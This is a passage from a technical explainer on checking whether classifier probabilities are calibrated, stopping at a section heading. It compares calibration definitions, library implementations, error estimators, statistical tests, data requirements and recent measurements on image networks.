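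Top-label calibration does not imply class-wise calibration. In an example from Resin and colleagues, a model always outputs 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for classes 1, 2 and 3, whose true frequencies are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. It always predicts class 1 and is right 40% of the time, so it is top-label calibrated. But class 2 has an output of 0.3 and a frequency of 0.5, so the model is not class-wise calibrated.

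Class-wise calibration does not even imply confidence calibration. Silva Filho and colleagues construct a counterexample from four groups of ten cases, though they say such exceptions are rare.

| Outputs for classes 1, 2, 3 | True classes 1, 2, 3 | Confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 4, 2, 4 | 0.4 | 4 of 10 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 3, 4, 3 | 0.4 | 3 of 10 |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0.0 | 5, 5, 0 | 0.6 | 5 of 10 |
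| 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 2, 7, 1 | 0.6 | 7 of 10 |

Of the 20 cases with an output of 0.4 for class 1, 8 (40%) belong to that class. The other outputs also match the frequencies of their classes. But of the 20 cases with a confidence (largest output) of 0.4, the classifier gets only 7 (35%) right. The third row counts towards the check on class 1 but not the check on confidence, because 0.4 is not its largest output.

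A model can also satisfy every condition except the strongest. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) describes a model whose outputs are the six orderings of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, all equally common. When the outputs are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the true frequencies are 0, 0.7 and 0.3. When they are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the frequencies are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The model gives class 2 a probability of 0.6 in both cases, and the true frequencies of class 2, 0.7 and 0.5, average to 0.6. Other errors cancel similarly, so the model is class-wise and top-label calibrated, even though it gives class 1 a probability of 0.1 in a group where class 1 never occurs.

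### Differences in trained networks

Such cancellation also occurs in practice. Gupta and Ramdas sorted a ResNet-50's predictions on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images into ten bins by confidence. In the bin from 0.5 to 0.6, the average confidence was 0.545 and the accuracy was nearly the same, but the network was right only about 20% of the time when it predicted one class and about 90% of the time when it predicted another.

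Part of this contrast may be due to chance. Nearly 92% of the images had a confidence of at least 0.9, so the remaining bins average only about ten images per predicted class. The top bin gives firmer evidence. Its gap between confidence and accuracy was about 0.01 overall but about 0.05 for one predicted class, which made up roughly 8% of the test set. That is about 800 images, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

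Across four network designs on CIFAR-10, top-label calibration error was often two to three times the confidence calibration error, depending on the design and the number of bins. The true ratio may be smaller, because splitting the data by predicted class leaves fewer images in each group, and random variation in small groups inflates the estimated error.

Kull and colleagues found a similar discrepancy between confidence and class-wise calibration. They applied temperature scaling to another network trained on CIFAR-10, then tested whether the remaining calibration errors were larger than chance would produce. The test did not reject confidence calibration at the 1% level, but it would have at the more usual 5% level (p = 0.017). It clearly rejected class-wise calibration (p < 0.0001). The outputs for one class were wrong in the same direction in every bin, and those for another class were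 wrong in the opposite direction. Temperature scaling divides all logits by a single number, so it cannot correct opposite errors in different classes.

Error sizes are not comparable across these definitions. Gupta and Ramdas measured both top-label and class-wise error for ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

| Dataset | Top-label error | Class-wise error, averaged over classes |
|---|---|---|
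| CIFAR-10 | 0.025 | 0.0046 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.118 | 0.0022 |

The top-label error is nearly five times as large on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, as on CIFAR-10, which has 10, but the class-wise error is about half as large. With 100 classes, most outputs for any image are close to zero and cannot be much too high, so averaging over all classes dilutes the errors that matter. Adding up the class-wise errors instead of averaging them gives 0.046 for CIFAR-10 and 0.22 for CIFAR-100, so CIFAR-100 again has the larger error.

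### Why the whole vector is so hard to check

Whole-vector calibration implies the other conditions, so it would be the natural one to test, but testing it directly takes a lot of data. It requires collecting cases with nearly the same outputs for every class and counting how often each class occurs among them.

Gupta and Ramdas describe a grid that divides each output's range into equal intervals. The table shows how many groups their formula gives with ten intervals per output, and how many test cases are needed to put 100 in each group. Even with 100 cases, a frequency near one half has a typical random error of 0.05.

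| Classes | Groups | Test cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 505 | 50,500 |
| 5 | 1,750 | 175,000 |
| 10 | 92,377 | 9.2 million |

These figures assume that cases spread evenly over the groups. Real outputs cluster where one class has nearly all the probability, so many groups would stay almost empty. Wider intervals reduce the number of groups, but they put cases with different vectors in the same group, where their errors can cancel. This is why Gupta and Ramdas call whole-vector calibration infeasible to achieve or verify with even four or five classes.

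*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) explains that the difficulty of checking calibration comes from the number of distinct predictions a model makes. This number can grow exponentially with the number of classes, but it doesn't have to. Even with many classes, it is easy to check a model that always outputs the class frequencies, or one that only produces four different vectors.

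For other models, one option is to check part of the vector. Vaicenavicius and colleagues merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into three groups, summed the outputs in each group, and checked the resulting three-class predictions with 25 and 100 bins. *Calibration tests in multi-class classification* (2019) calls such partial views "calibration lenses". A lens can also cover the five largest outputs, for example.

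Resin and colleagues suggest combining three simple checks. The first is confidence calibration, which needs only one reliability diagram (a plot of observed frequency against stated probability), while class-wise and top-label calibration each need at least one diagram per class. The second compares average outputs with class frequencies. The third uses a table of predicted against true classes to check whether each predicted class is the most common true class among the cases assigned to it.

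The model in the patient example would fail this combination of checks. Its average output for disease 1 is at least 0.3, because half of the patients get 0.6, but only 10% of patients have the disease. The model with six orderings would pass all three checks. Resin and colleagues say that the approach still has to be tried in practice.

### Which claim a decision needs

The right calibration claim to test depends on how people will use the outputs. Zhao and colleagues address this by asking which users could correctly predict their average losses from the model's outputs alone.

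Confidence calibration suits a user who either accepts the predicted class or abstains, if all wrong classes are equally bad. Gupta's support tickets are an example. If the confidences are calibrated, no other confidence threshold does better than the 0.80 that follows from Gupta's costs. A rule that also uses the predicted class may still do better. In the patient example, a doctor who trusted only predictions of disease 2 would make no mistakes among the patients treated, whereas a confidence threshold must accept the predictions for both groups or for neither.

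Class-wise calibration suits decisions about one class at a time, such as whether to act on a possible tumour, where false alarms and misses are not equally harmful. Only whole-vector calibration covers every possible loss. Vaicenavicius and colleagues give the example of a car whose classifier outputs 0.9 for no creature, 0.1 for a person and 0 for an animal. Another classifier outputs 0.9 for no creature, 0 for a person and 0.1 for an animal. Both have a confidence of 0.9, but the car may need to behave differently in the two cases.

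Zhao and colleagues propose a compromise called decision calibration. It requires that predicted probabilities estimate average losses correctly only for users who choose among a limited number of actions. The data needed grows polynomially with the numbers of actions and classes, instead of exponentially with the number of classes.

### Two classes

With two classes, most of these calibration conditions are equivalent. The outputs are q and 1 − q, so either one determines the other. If a fraction q of the cases with these outputs belong to class 1, the remaining 1 − q belong to class 2. Calibration of the positive-class probability, class-wise calibration and whole-vector calibration are therefore the same condition. Top-label calibration is also equivalent, because the predicted class and its confidence together determine q.

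Vaicenavicius et al. and Silva Filho et al. write that confidence calibration is also equivalent for two classes. A simple example shows that this is incorrect. Half of the cases get 0.8 for class 1, and 70% of those cases belong to class 1. The other half get 0.2, and 10% of those belong to class 1.

| Output for class 1 | Frequency of class 1 | Predicted class | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
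| 0.8 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Every case has a confidence of 0.8, and the overall accuracy is (0.7 + 0.9)/2 = 0.8. The confidence error is therefore zero, even though every stated probability is off by 0.1.

The confidence is the larger of q and 1 − q, so a confidence check merges cases with an output of 0.8 and cases with an output of 0.2. This model overstates class 1 in both groups, so it is overconfident when it predicts class 1 and underconfident when it predicts class 2. If the frequencies were 0.7 and 0.3 instead, the model would be overconfident about both classes, and both scoring methods would give an error of 0.1. A confidence check can detect general overconfidence but may miss a bias towards one class. When cases are grouped by exact output value, the confidence error cannot exceed the error of the class 1 probability, because merging groups can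 cancel errors but not increase them.

The hidden bias can lead to bad decisions. If a false alarm has a loss of 3 and a miss has a loss of 1, the threshold for acting is 0.75, so a user would act on every output of 0.8. The average loss from acting is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 per case, compared with 0.7 for not acting. Comparing averages would reveal the problem here, because the mean output for class 1 is 0.5 but its frequency is 0.4.

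### What software libraries compute

Many libraries use different definitions for two-class and multi-class problems. scikit-learn's *calibration_curve* assumes a two-class problem. It takes the probabilities of the positive class and returns the fraction of positive cases in each bin. The user guide chapter *Probability calibration* also defines calibration by the frequency of the positive class. A user can test the class-wise calibration of a multi-class model by passing the outputs for one class at a time and treating all other classes as negative.

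*Calibration Error*, in the documentation for version 1.3.0 of the PyTorch metrics library TorchMetrics, describes both the two-class and the multi-class function as "top-label" calibration error. However, its worked examples show that the two functions compute different things and that neither follows Gupta and Ramdas's formula.

The two-class example has outputs of 0.25, 0.25, 0.55, 0.75 and 0.75, and only the last three cases are positive. With two bins, the largest gap in the documentation is 0.317. That is the gap between the average output of the last three cases, 0.683, and their positive frequency of 1. Scoring by confidence would turn the two outputs of 0.25 into confidences of 0.75, put all five cases in the same bin and give 0.29. The two-class function therefore scores the positive-class probability. (The average error is 0.29 under both methods, so it does not reveal the difference.)

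The multi-class function measures confidence calibration, as the example in its documentation shows. Three of the four cases fall in the middle bin, with confidences of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.60, and one of the three predictions is right. The largest gap in the documentation is 0.233, which is the difference between the average confidence of these three cases and their accuracy of one third. Top-label calibration requires separating the cases by predicted class, which would make the largest gap 0.55.

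Given enough data, the two-class model with outputs of 0.8 and 0.2 would thus have an error of 0.1 if a user passed its class 1 probabilities to the two-class function, and an error of 0 if the user passed both outputs to the multi-class function. *Expected calibration error (ECE)* (Fradet, 2023), a metric shared on Hugging Face, follows the same convention because it calls the TorchMetrics functions directly. The source code of PyHealth, a library for medical prediction, also scores class 1 in two-class problems and the top prediction in multi-class ones.

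Other libraries separate the definitions. MAPIE's *Metrics for Calibration* lists ECE and top-label ECE separately, and its *Theoretical Description* uses the definition of Gupta and Ramdas. TorchUncertainty's source code has a separate class-wise error. PyCalib, by Silva Filho and colleagues, has both confidence and class-wise versions.

Calibration software can report different calibration errors for a single-sigmoid network and a two-output softmax network even when their probabilities are identical. Passing the class 1 probability from each network to the same two-class function avoids this.

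## How is calibration measured on a finite test set?

The conditions in the previous section concern true frequencies, which nobody knows for a real network. A test set has a limited number of labelled cases, so any calibration figure is an estimate. It can be much too high or much too low, depending on the method and the amount of data.

### A hundred cases by hand

Suppose a network classifies 100 test images and reports only three different confidences.

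| Confidence | Cases | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share of cases × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 20 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.95 | 40 | 34 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The diagonal of a reliability diagram marks perfect calibration, where accuracy equals confidence. Here the middle point lies on the diagonal and the other two lie below it, so the network looks overconfident at 0.55 and 0.95.

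Real networks rarely give two inputs the same confidence, so the usual method sorts the cases into bins, often 10 to 20 of equal width. Lane recommends placing each point at the average confidence of its bin, because the centre of the bin can be misleading when the cases cluster at one end. Error bars help show how uncertain each bin's accuracy is. The standard errors of the three accuracies above are 0.11, 0.07 and 0.06, so even the larger gaps are uncertain.

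The expected calibration error (ECE) weights the gap in each bin by its number of cases:

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of cases in bin b and n the total. For the 100 images it is 0.02 + 0.00 + 0.04 = 0.06. The average confidence, 0.79, also exceeds the overall accuracy, 0.73, by 0.06. The two figures agree because no bin is underconfident. If the ECE were larger than the difference between the averages, the network would be overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others.

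### Error that comes from noise

Even a perfectly calibrated network usually has an ECE above 0 on a finite test set, so an ECE of 0.06 does not necessarily mean that the confidences are wrong by six percentage points on average. Take 100 cases with an output of 0.5 and a true probability of 0.5. The number of positive cases differs from 50 by about four on average, which gives an average gap of 0.04. If the outputs differ slightly and narrow bins split the cases into ten groups of ten, the average gap rises to 0.12. Positive and negative gaps do not cancel because ECE uses their absolute values.

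The same calculation works for the 100 images. If the three confidences were exactly right, the ECE would still average 0.05, and it would be 0.06 or more in about 38% of test sets of this size. The measured ECE is therefore very weak evidence of miscalibration.

In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) found that this upward bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models. Noise can only raise the measured gap in a bin when the true gap is zero, whereas it raises and lowers the measured gap about equally often when the true gap is large. They showed the effect by simulating a perfectly calibrated model a million times, with 200 cases, 15 equal-width bins and confidences distributed like those of a real image network.

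*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) gives the size of the bias for squared calibration error. If a calibrated model's outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average squared gap with K equal-width bins and n cases is about K/(6n). With 15 bins and 1,000 cases, this is 0.0025, the same as a gap of 0.05 in every bin.

The bias can lead to wrong choices between models. A model tested on 1,000 cases will tend to have a higher ECE than an equally calibrated one tested on 10,000. Roelofs and colleagues also used the ordinary binned estimate to choose among three recalibration methods for each of ten networks. It picked the same method as their reference in only three cases, while a less biased estimate did so in seven. (The reference was itself an estimate, from curves fitted to the data.)

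### Errors that bins hide

Wide bins can hide miscalibration because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose half of the cases in a bin have a confidence of 0.65 and are right 75% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 0.75 and are right 65% of the time. The average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.70, so the bin has no gap, although every confidence is wrong by 0.10.

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that with unlimited data, the binned calibration error is never larger than the true error but can be much smaller. For any set of bins, they give a case where the binned error is 0 and the true root-mean-square error is at least 0.49. They also recalibrated an ImageNet network and measured its error on 25,000 images. The error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice as high with more bins.

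Since small bins add noise and large bins hide errors, the ECE can be too high or too low, and the result also depends on where the bin edges are. In this example, 100 cases again have three confidences:

| Confidence | Cases | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.92 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 45 |

The ECE for the same outputs and labels changes with the choice of bins. Two equal-width bins, divided at 0.75, combine the last two groups and give an ECE of 0.033. Two equal-count bins, with 50 cases each, combine the first two groups and give 0.047. Keeping all three groups separate gives 0.097.

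Roelofs and colleagues found equal-count bins less biased in their simulations, but Lane notes that these bins can be very wide where cases are scarce. Chatterjee and Barber cite a proposal to let the number of bins grow with the cube root of the number of cases, which suggests about 10 bins for 1,000 cases and 20 for 8,000. In their own simulations, a fixed 10 bins missed errors that changed direction often, while one bin for every 20 cases gave a persistent upward bias.

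No estimator of calibration error, whether or not it uses bins, can work for every model. Suppose two models give outputs that are all close to 0.5, with no two exactly equal. For the first, the true probability is 0.5 at every output. For the second, it is 1 at some outputs and 0 at others, mixed so finely that the pattern looks random. Each output occurs only once in the test set, so the labels look like coin tosses for both models. But the mean squared calibration error is 0 for the first and 0.25 for the second, so any estimator must be wrong by at least 0.125 on average for one of them. Chatterjee and Barber state a general version of this result for any sample size. Useful estimates therefore depend on assuming that cases with similar outputs have similar true probabilities.

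### Correcting for noise

One remedy is to estimate how much of each squared gap comes from noise and subtract it. If ȳ_b is the observed frequency in a bin and c̄_b the average output, the corrected squared error is

Σ (n_b/n) × [(ȳ_b − c̄_b)² − ȳ_b(1 − ȳ_b)/(n_b − 1)]

The subtracted term is an unbiased estimate of the variance of ȳ_b. For the 100 images, the squared error is 0.0060 before the correction and 0.0002 after it, so chance could account for nearly all of the uncorrected error. The corrected value can be negative, in which case people usually report 0.

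This correction comes from weather forecasting. Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of cases it needs grows with the square root of the number of bins, whereas the number needed for the uncorrected estimate grows in proportion to the number of bins. The correction does not recover errors that cancel within a bin, and it fails for a bin with a single case, where n_b − 1 is zero. *h-calibration* (2025) therefore reports ECE with both equal-width and equal-count bins but corrects only the equal-count version.

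Roelofs and colleagues propose another estimate, called ECE_SWEEP, that chooses the number of bins from the data. It starts with two equal-count bins and adds more until accuracy no longer rises steadily with confidence, then uses the last number of bins for which it did. They reason that a drop in accuracy at higher confidence is more likely to be noise than a real property of the network. In their tests, the bias correction did better for perfectly calibrated models and the sweep did better for miscalibrated ones.

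Chatterjee and Barber avoid choosing bins by comparing neighbours. They sort the cases by output q, with labels y of 0 or 1, and compute

rankECE = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − qᵢ)(yᵢ₊₁ − qᵢ₊₁)

If the outputs are calibrated, the two factors in each product are independent and average zero, so the products also average zero. If the class's true frequency is 0.7 where the outputs are near 0.8, each factor there averages −0.1 and each product averages 0.01, the squared error. The expected value of rankECE never exceeds the true squared error, and falls far below it only if the error changes very quickly from one output to the next.

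The method was tested on simulated data and on four sentiment classifiers, using 100 to 10,000 product reviews. Its estimates were closer to the reference value than binned estimates made with most of the tested rules for choosing the number of bins. But the true calibration error on the reviews was unknown, so the reference there was a bias-corrected binned estimate from 50,000 reviews.

### Cumulative differences and smooth errors

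Another approach adds up the errors in order of output. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, sort the cases from the lowest output to the highest and compute

C_k = (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − qⱼ), summed over the first k cases

A plot of C_k against k/n is roughly flat where the outputs are calibrated. Elsewhere, its slope is the size of the miscalibration. The plot can be summarised by its largest distance from zero or by its range, which is its highest value minus its lowest. The range equals the largest total error over any interval of outputs.

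For the 100 images, C is −0.02 after the images at 0.55, still −0.02 after those at 0.75, and −0.06 at the end. The range is therefore about 0.06, apart from small variations that depend on the order of images with equal confidence. To judge this number, let

σ = (1/n) × √(Σ qⱼ(1 − qⱼ))

which is 0.038 here. For large samples, a calibrated model has an average range of about 1.6σ, or 0.061, so the observed range is what chance alone would produce.

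The cumulative method needs no bins, but its result is not an average gap. An error of 0.10 that affects only a fifth of the cases gives a range of 0.02. Errors in opposite directions also partly cancel. If all cases come from the two groups in the earlier example, with confidences of 0.65 and 0.75, the range is 0.05, even though every confidence is wrong by 0.10.

The smooth calibration error from the second section also needs no bins. On a test set, it is the largest average of (y − q) × h(q) over the cases that any permitted function h can give. For the 100 images, the best choice is h = −1 everywhere, which gives 0.06. For the groups at 0.65 and 0.75, the slope limit means h can differ by at most 0.10 between the two outputs, so the smooth error is only 0.005. This measure gives little weight to errors that cancel between nearby outputs, which makes it stable when outputs change slightly.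 It is unsuitable for measuring the average gap at each exact output.

### Measuring the error by trying to correct it

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, estimate calibration error from how well a correction works on new cases. They divide the test set into five parts, fit a recalibration function g on four of them and apply it to the fifth, then repeat this for each part. For the average absolute gap, the estimate is the mean over held-out cases of

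sign(g(q) − q) × (y − q)

The sign is +1 if the correction raises the output and −1 if it lowers it. If g corrects a real error, the held-out labels differ from the outputs in the predicted direction on average, so the mean is positive. If g only fits noise, the mean is near zero. On average, the estimate cannot exceed the true error, and it equals the true error if g always moves the output in the right direction, even by the wrong amount.

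To compare estimators on data with a known calibration error, Berta and colleagues took the outputs of 176 two-class and 168 multi-class classifiers, fitted a model of the true probabilities, and drew new labels from that model. In the two-class tests of the absolute gap, most methods that fit and evaluate on the same cases overestimated the gap in 69% to 98% of trials. Versions of V-ECE overestimated it in 13% to 34%.

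V-ECE was the most accurate of five methods for multi-class errors. With two classes, ordinary ECE with 15 equal-count bins was about as accurate as the default V-ECE for the absolute gap. V-ECE also tends to underestimate the error. With two classes, its median estimate was 84% of the true absolute gap but only 37% of the true squared gap. Many of these two-class models were already well calibrated, which makes the error hard to measure by any method.

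### What proper scores add

A proper score needs no bins, since it compares each output directly with its label. The two common ones are the Brier score, which is the average squared error, and log loss, which is the average cross-entropy. If we treat "the prediction is correct" as the event, the 100 images have a Brier score of 0.1815 and a log loss of 0.564. (Some software adds up the squared errors for both classes, which doubles the Brier score, so a report should give the formula.)

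Neither score measures calibration alone. A standard decomposition splits the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Let ȳ be the overall frequency of the event, here 0.73. Then:

- Reliability is Σ (n_b/n)(ȳ_b − c̄_b)², the squared calibration error. It is 0.0060 here, and lower is better.
- Resolution is Σ (n_b/n)(ȳ_b − ȳ)², which shows how well the outputs separate cases with different frequencies. It is 0.0216, and higher is better.
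- Uncertainty is ȳ(1 − ȳ), the score of a constant forecast equal to the overall frequency. It is 0.1971 and does not depend on how the network assigns its confidences.

The sum is 0.0060 − 0.0216 + 0.1971 = 0.1815. Replacing each confidence with the observed accuracy of its group would remove the reliability term and lower the score to 0.1755. Log loss splits the same way, into 0.032 − 0.052 + 0.583, with Kullback–Leibler divergences in place of squared differences.

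The split explains why the slightly miscalibrated predictor in the first section had a lower squared error than the calibrated constant forecast. The predictor's resolution lowered its error by more than its miscalibration raised it, and the constant forecast had no resolution.

The split is exact only when all cases in a group have the same output. Lane points out that if every output is different and each case forms its own group, resolution and uncertainty cancel and the reliability term equals the whole score. Estimating the parts therefore requires bins or a fitted curve, with the same problems as ECE. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) gives a version of the split that replaces fixed bins with isotonic regression, which fits the best curve that never falls as the output rises.

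Lane also recommends reporting the square root of the Brier score when the test set is small, because it is an upper bound on the calibration error. The bound is loose, at 0.43 for the 100 images. A few cases can dominate the log loss. One wrong prediction with a confidence of 0.9999, perhaps caused by a labelling error, would add about 0.09 to the log loss over 100 cases but only 0.01 to the Brier score.

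### Slope, intercept and tests

A fitted curve can show what kind of miscalibration a network has. The simplest is a straight line on the logit scale:

logit(true probability) = a + b × logit(output)

A calibrated model has an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. A slope below 1 means the outputs are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too moderate. If the slope is 1, a negative intercept means all the outputs are too high.

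Fitting this line to the 100 images by logistic regression gives an intercept of 0.05 and a slope of 0.64, which suggests that the confidences are too extreme. But the 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from about 0.2 to 1.1, so it includes 1.

A likelihood ratio test checks both numbers together. The total log loss is 56.4 for the original confidences and 54.1 for the fitted line. The test statistic is twice the difference, 4.6. If the model is calibrated, this statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, one for each fitted number. The p-value, the probability that a calibrated model would produce a statistic at least this large, is 0.10.

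Other tests give different answers for the same 100 images:

| Test | Statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| ECE compared with its distribution under calibration | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| Intercept and slope | 4.6 | 0.10 |
| Spiegelhalter's z | 2.04 | 0.04 |
| Chi-square on the three groups | 9.2 | 0.03 |

Spiegelhalter's z compares the Brier score with its expected value for a calibrated model. The chi-square test adds up, over the groups, the squared difference between observed and expected counts divided by the variance of the observed count. The images with confidence 0.95 strongly affect both results. If that confidence were right, six or more errors in 40 images would have only a 1.4% chance of occurring. ECE gives the gap of 0.10 the same weight per image at 0.95 as at 0.55, although chance produces such a gap much less often at 0.95.

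The evidence against calibration here is borderline, and someone could reach either conclusion by choosing the test after seeing the results. The chi-square approximation is also doubtful because the top group has only two expected errors. Continuous outputs make the problem worse, since each distinct output may have just one case.

Ebrahim (2026), in *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression*, compared about 30 tests in simulations of this situation. Five detected bad models well and had the correct rate of false alarms. One was the GiViTI test, which extends the straight line on the logit scale to a more flexible curve. Ebrahim recommends using several good tests with a calibration plot, because formal tests often miss problems that a plot reveals.

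Tests designed to detect any form of miscalibration can be weak at detecting simple errors. Chatterjee and Barber derive a test from rankECE that, with enough data, detects any fixed form of miscalibration. With 1,000 outputs near 0.5, their formula implies that a constant gap between the outputs and the true probabilities must be about 0.11 for the expected statistic to reach the 5% threshold. A test that compares the average output with the observed frequency would reach its threshold at a gap of about 0.03.

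No real model is perfectly calibrated, so on a very large test set a good statistical test will reject the hypothesis that the model is calibrated, even if the error is too small to matter. A p-value therefore needs to be accompanied by an estimate of the error's size.

### The multi-class linear log odds method

Vennos, Xing and Franck (2026), in *Multiclass Calibration Assessment and Recalibration of Probability Predictions*, extend the slope and intercept to any number of classes. They choose one of the c classes as a baseline and fit a line for each of the others:

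ln(gⱼ/g_c) = ln δⱼ + γⱼ × ln(qⱼ/q_c)

Here qⱼ is the network's output for class j, gⱼ is the corrected probability, and q_c and g_c are the same quantities for the baseline class. The corrected probabilities must add up to one. If every δ and γ is 1, they equal the network's outputs. Suppose the network's output for aeroplane is 100 times its output for truck, the baseline class. With δ = 1 and γ = 0.7 for aeroplane, the corrected ratio is 100^0.7, or about 25 to 1.

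The test compares the log loss when every δ and γ is 1 with the log loss at their best-fitting values. If the model is calibrated, twice the difference in total log loss approximately follows a chi-square distribution with 2(c − 1) degrees of freedom. With two classes, this is the slope and intercept test above. The method needs only the model's probabilities, so it also works for models without logits, such as random forests.

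Vennos and colleagues applied the test to a network that sorts CIFAR-10 images into ten classes. On 2,000 held-out images, the statistic was 123 with 18 degrees of freedom, which is strong evidence of miscalibration. They then corrected the outputs with parameters fitted on 8,000 other images and compared the result with temperature scaling.

| Outputs | ECE | p-value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.035 | below 0.001 |
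| After temperature scaling | 0.020 | 0.002 |
| After linear log odds correction | 0.021 | 0.133 |

ECE was almost the same after both corrections, but the test rejected calibration only for temperature scaling. The rejection was due to the parameters for cats and dogs. ECE can miss such errors because it merges all the predicted classes.

The comparison somewhat favours the linear log odds correction, because the test checks for the same kind of error that this correction removes. A p-value of 0.133 also does not establish calibration, because the test may miss errors that are not linear on the log odds scale, and may miss linear ones if the test set is small. In simulations with ten classes and 400 to 5,000 cases, the test detected a shift in one class more often as the shift or the sample grew. The choice of baseline class can change the result, although Vennos and colleagues found that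 this effect was very small.

### How much data a check needs

The accuracy in a bin has a 95% margin of error of about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n_b), where p is the accuracy and n_b is the number of cases in the bin. For a margin of 0.05 when p is near 0.5, the bin needs about 385 cases. Halving the margin requires four times as many.

The number of test cases needed depends on the calibration claim being checked. The table gives this number for equally common classes, with 385 cases in each bin. The first two rows assume that cases are spread evenly over the bins. Real outputs are not, so more cases are usually needed in practice.

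| Check | 10 classes | 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, ten bins | 3,850 | 3,850 |
| Top-label, ten bins for each predicted class | 38,500 | 385,000 |
| Class-wise, only one bin starting at 0.5 for each class | at least 1,925 | at least 19,250 |

The last row follows from the average output. If a class has a frequency of 1% and its output averages 0.01, at most 2% of cases can have an output of 0.5 or more for that class. Patel, Beluch and colleagues (2020) had the same shortage when fitting corrections for 100 classes, each with one positive case for every 99 negative ones, so they pooled classes with similar frequencies (*Multi-Class Uncertainty Calibration via Mutual Information Maximization-Based Binning*). Pooling reduces noise, but in a calibration check it can hide opposite errors in the pooled classes.

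The linear log odds test has 18 parameters for 10 classes and 198 for 100. As classes are added, the number of test cases it requires therefore grows much more slowly than the number required for a grid over all the outputs, but rare classes may still have too few cases to estimate their parameters.

*On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proves that any test that can distinguish perfect calibration of the whole vector from a large departure needs a number of cases that grows exponentially with the number of classes, so a better estimator cannot remove this requirement. *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under ℓp Error* (2025) describes weaker definitions of the error for which the number of cases needed grows only polynomially.

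### What to report

Because so many choices affect the result, an ECE on its own is hard to interpret. A minimal calibration report gives the following, with the choices made before anyone looks at the test results:

- Claim: which form of calibration the check concerns, and the number of test cases, in total and for each class. The cases should not have played any part in training or recalibration.
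- Estimator: the formula, including whether it uses absolute or squared gaps and whether it corrects for noise. For two classes, equal-count ECE is a reasonable choice for the absolute gap, and the bias-corrected version for the squared gap. V-ECE suits multi-class errors.
- Bins: their number, whether they have equal width or equal counts, and the result with at least one other choice. A reliability diagram with error bars shows where the gaps are.
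- Uncertainty: a confidence interval, and the value that a calibrated model would get on a test set of this size. Bootstrapping, which repeats the calculation on random samples drawn with replacement from the test cases, can give the interval. It adds noise of its own, so it works better with a bias-corrected estimate than with plain ECE. For the second figure, one can keep the outputs, draw new labels with those probabilities many times, and recompute the estimate.
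- Proper score: the Brier score or log loss, so that a model with uninformative but calibrated outputs does not look good.

For the 100 images, the report could give a confidence ECE of 0.060, computed from three groups with identical confidences, and note that a calibrated network would average 0.050. Average confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.06, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.14. The slope is 0.64, with an interval from 0.2 to 1.1, and the Brier score is 0.18. The network may therefore be overconfident, but 100 images are too few to tell.

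## How well calibrated are trained networks today?

Recent measurements of ECE, before any correction, range from about 0.02 to more than 0.6, depending on the network and the test data. Language models are usually overconfident when they classify text, while some of the most accurate image networks are underconfident. Most of these measurements compare confidence with accuracy, so they can miss a bias towards one class.

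### Image networks

In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that the image networks of the time were systematically overconfident, and their paper prompted many further studies of calibration. In 2021, Minderer and colleagues reported that newer networks were both more accurate and better calibrated. According to Lane, they found that a network's structure mattered more for calibration than its size, and that networks without convolutions (small filters that slide across an image) were among the best calibrated. One such network is the Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them as a sequence, as a language model does with words.

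Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested whether this improvement had continued. They compared three networks published in 2022 and 2023 (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones (ResNet, the Vision Transformer and the Swin Transformer), using one trained network of each kind from a public library. They split the ImageNet validation images at random, with 90% for testing and 10% for fitting corrections. Their main measure was ECE with 15 equal-count bins. (Their methods section describes the bins as equally spaced, but the pattern was the same with 25 and 50 bins.)

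The newer networks were more accurate but had larger calibration errors. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of images correctly and had an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for the Vision Transformer. Reliability diagrams showed that the newer networks were underconfident. If ConvNeXt was underconfident in every bin, its average confidence was about 77%, nine percentage points below its accuracy.

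Most of this error was easy to remove. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer, which left ConvNeXt slightly better calibrated, but it had little effect on the Swin Transformer. Mixing the scaled outputs with the original ones and with equal probabilities for all classes added little for the newer networks. Two methods more flexible than temperature scaling, one based on isotonic regression and the other on smooth curves called splines, did better than it for all six networks.

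### Corrupted and unusual images

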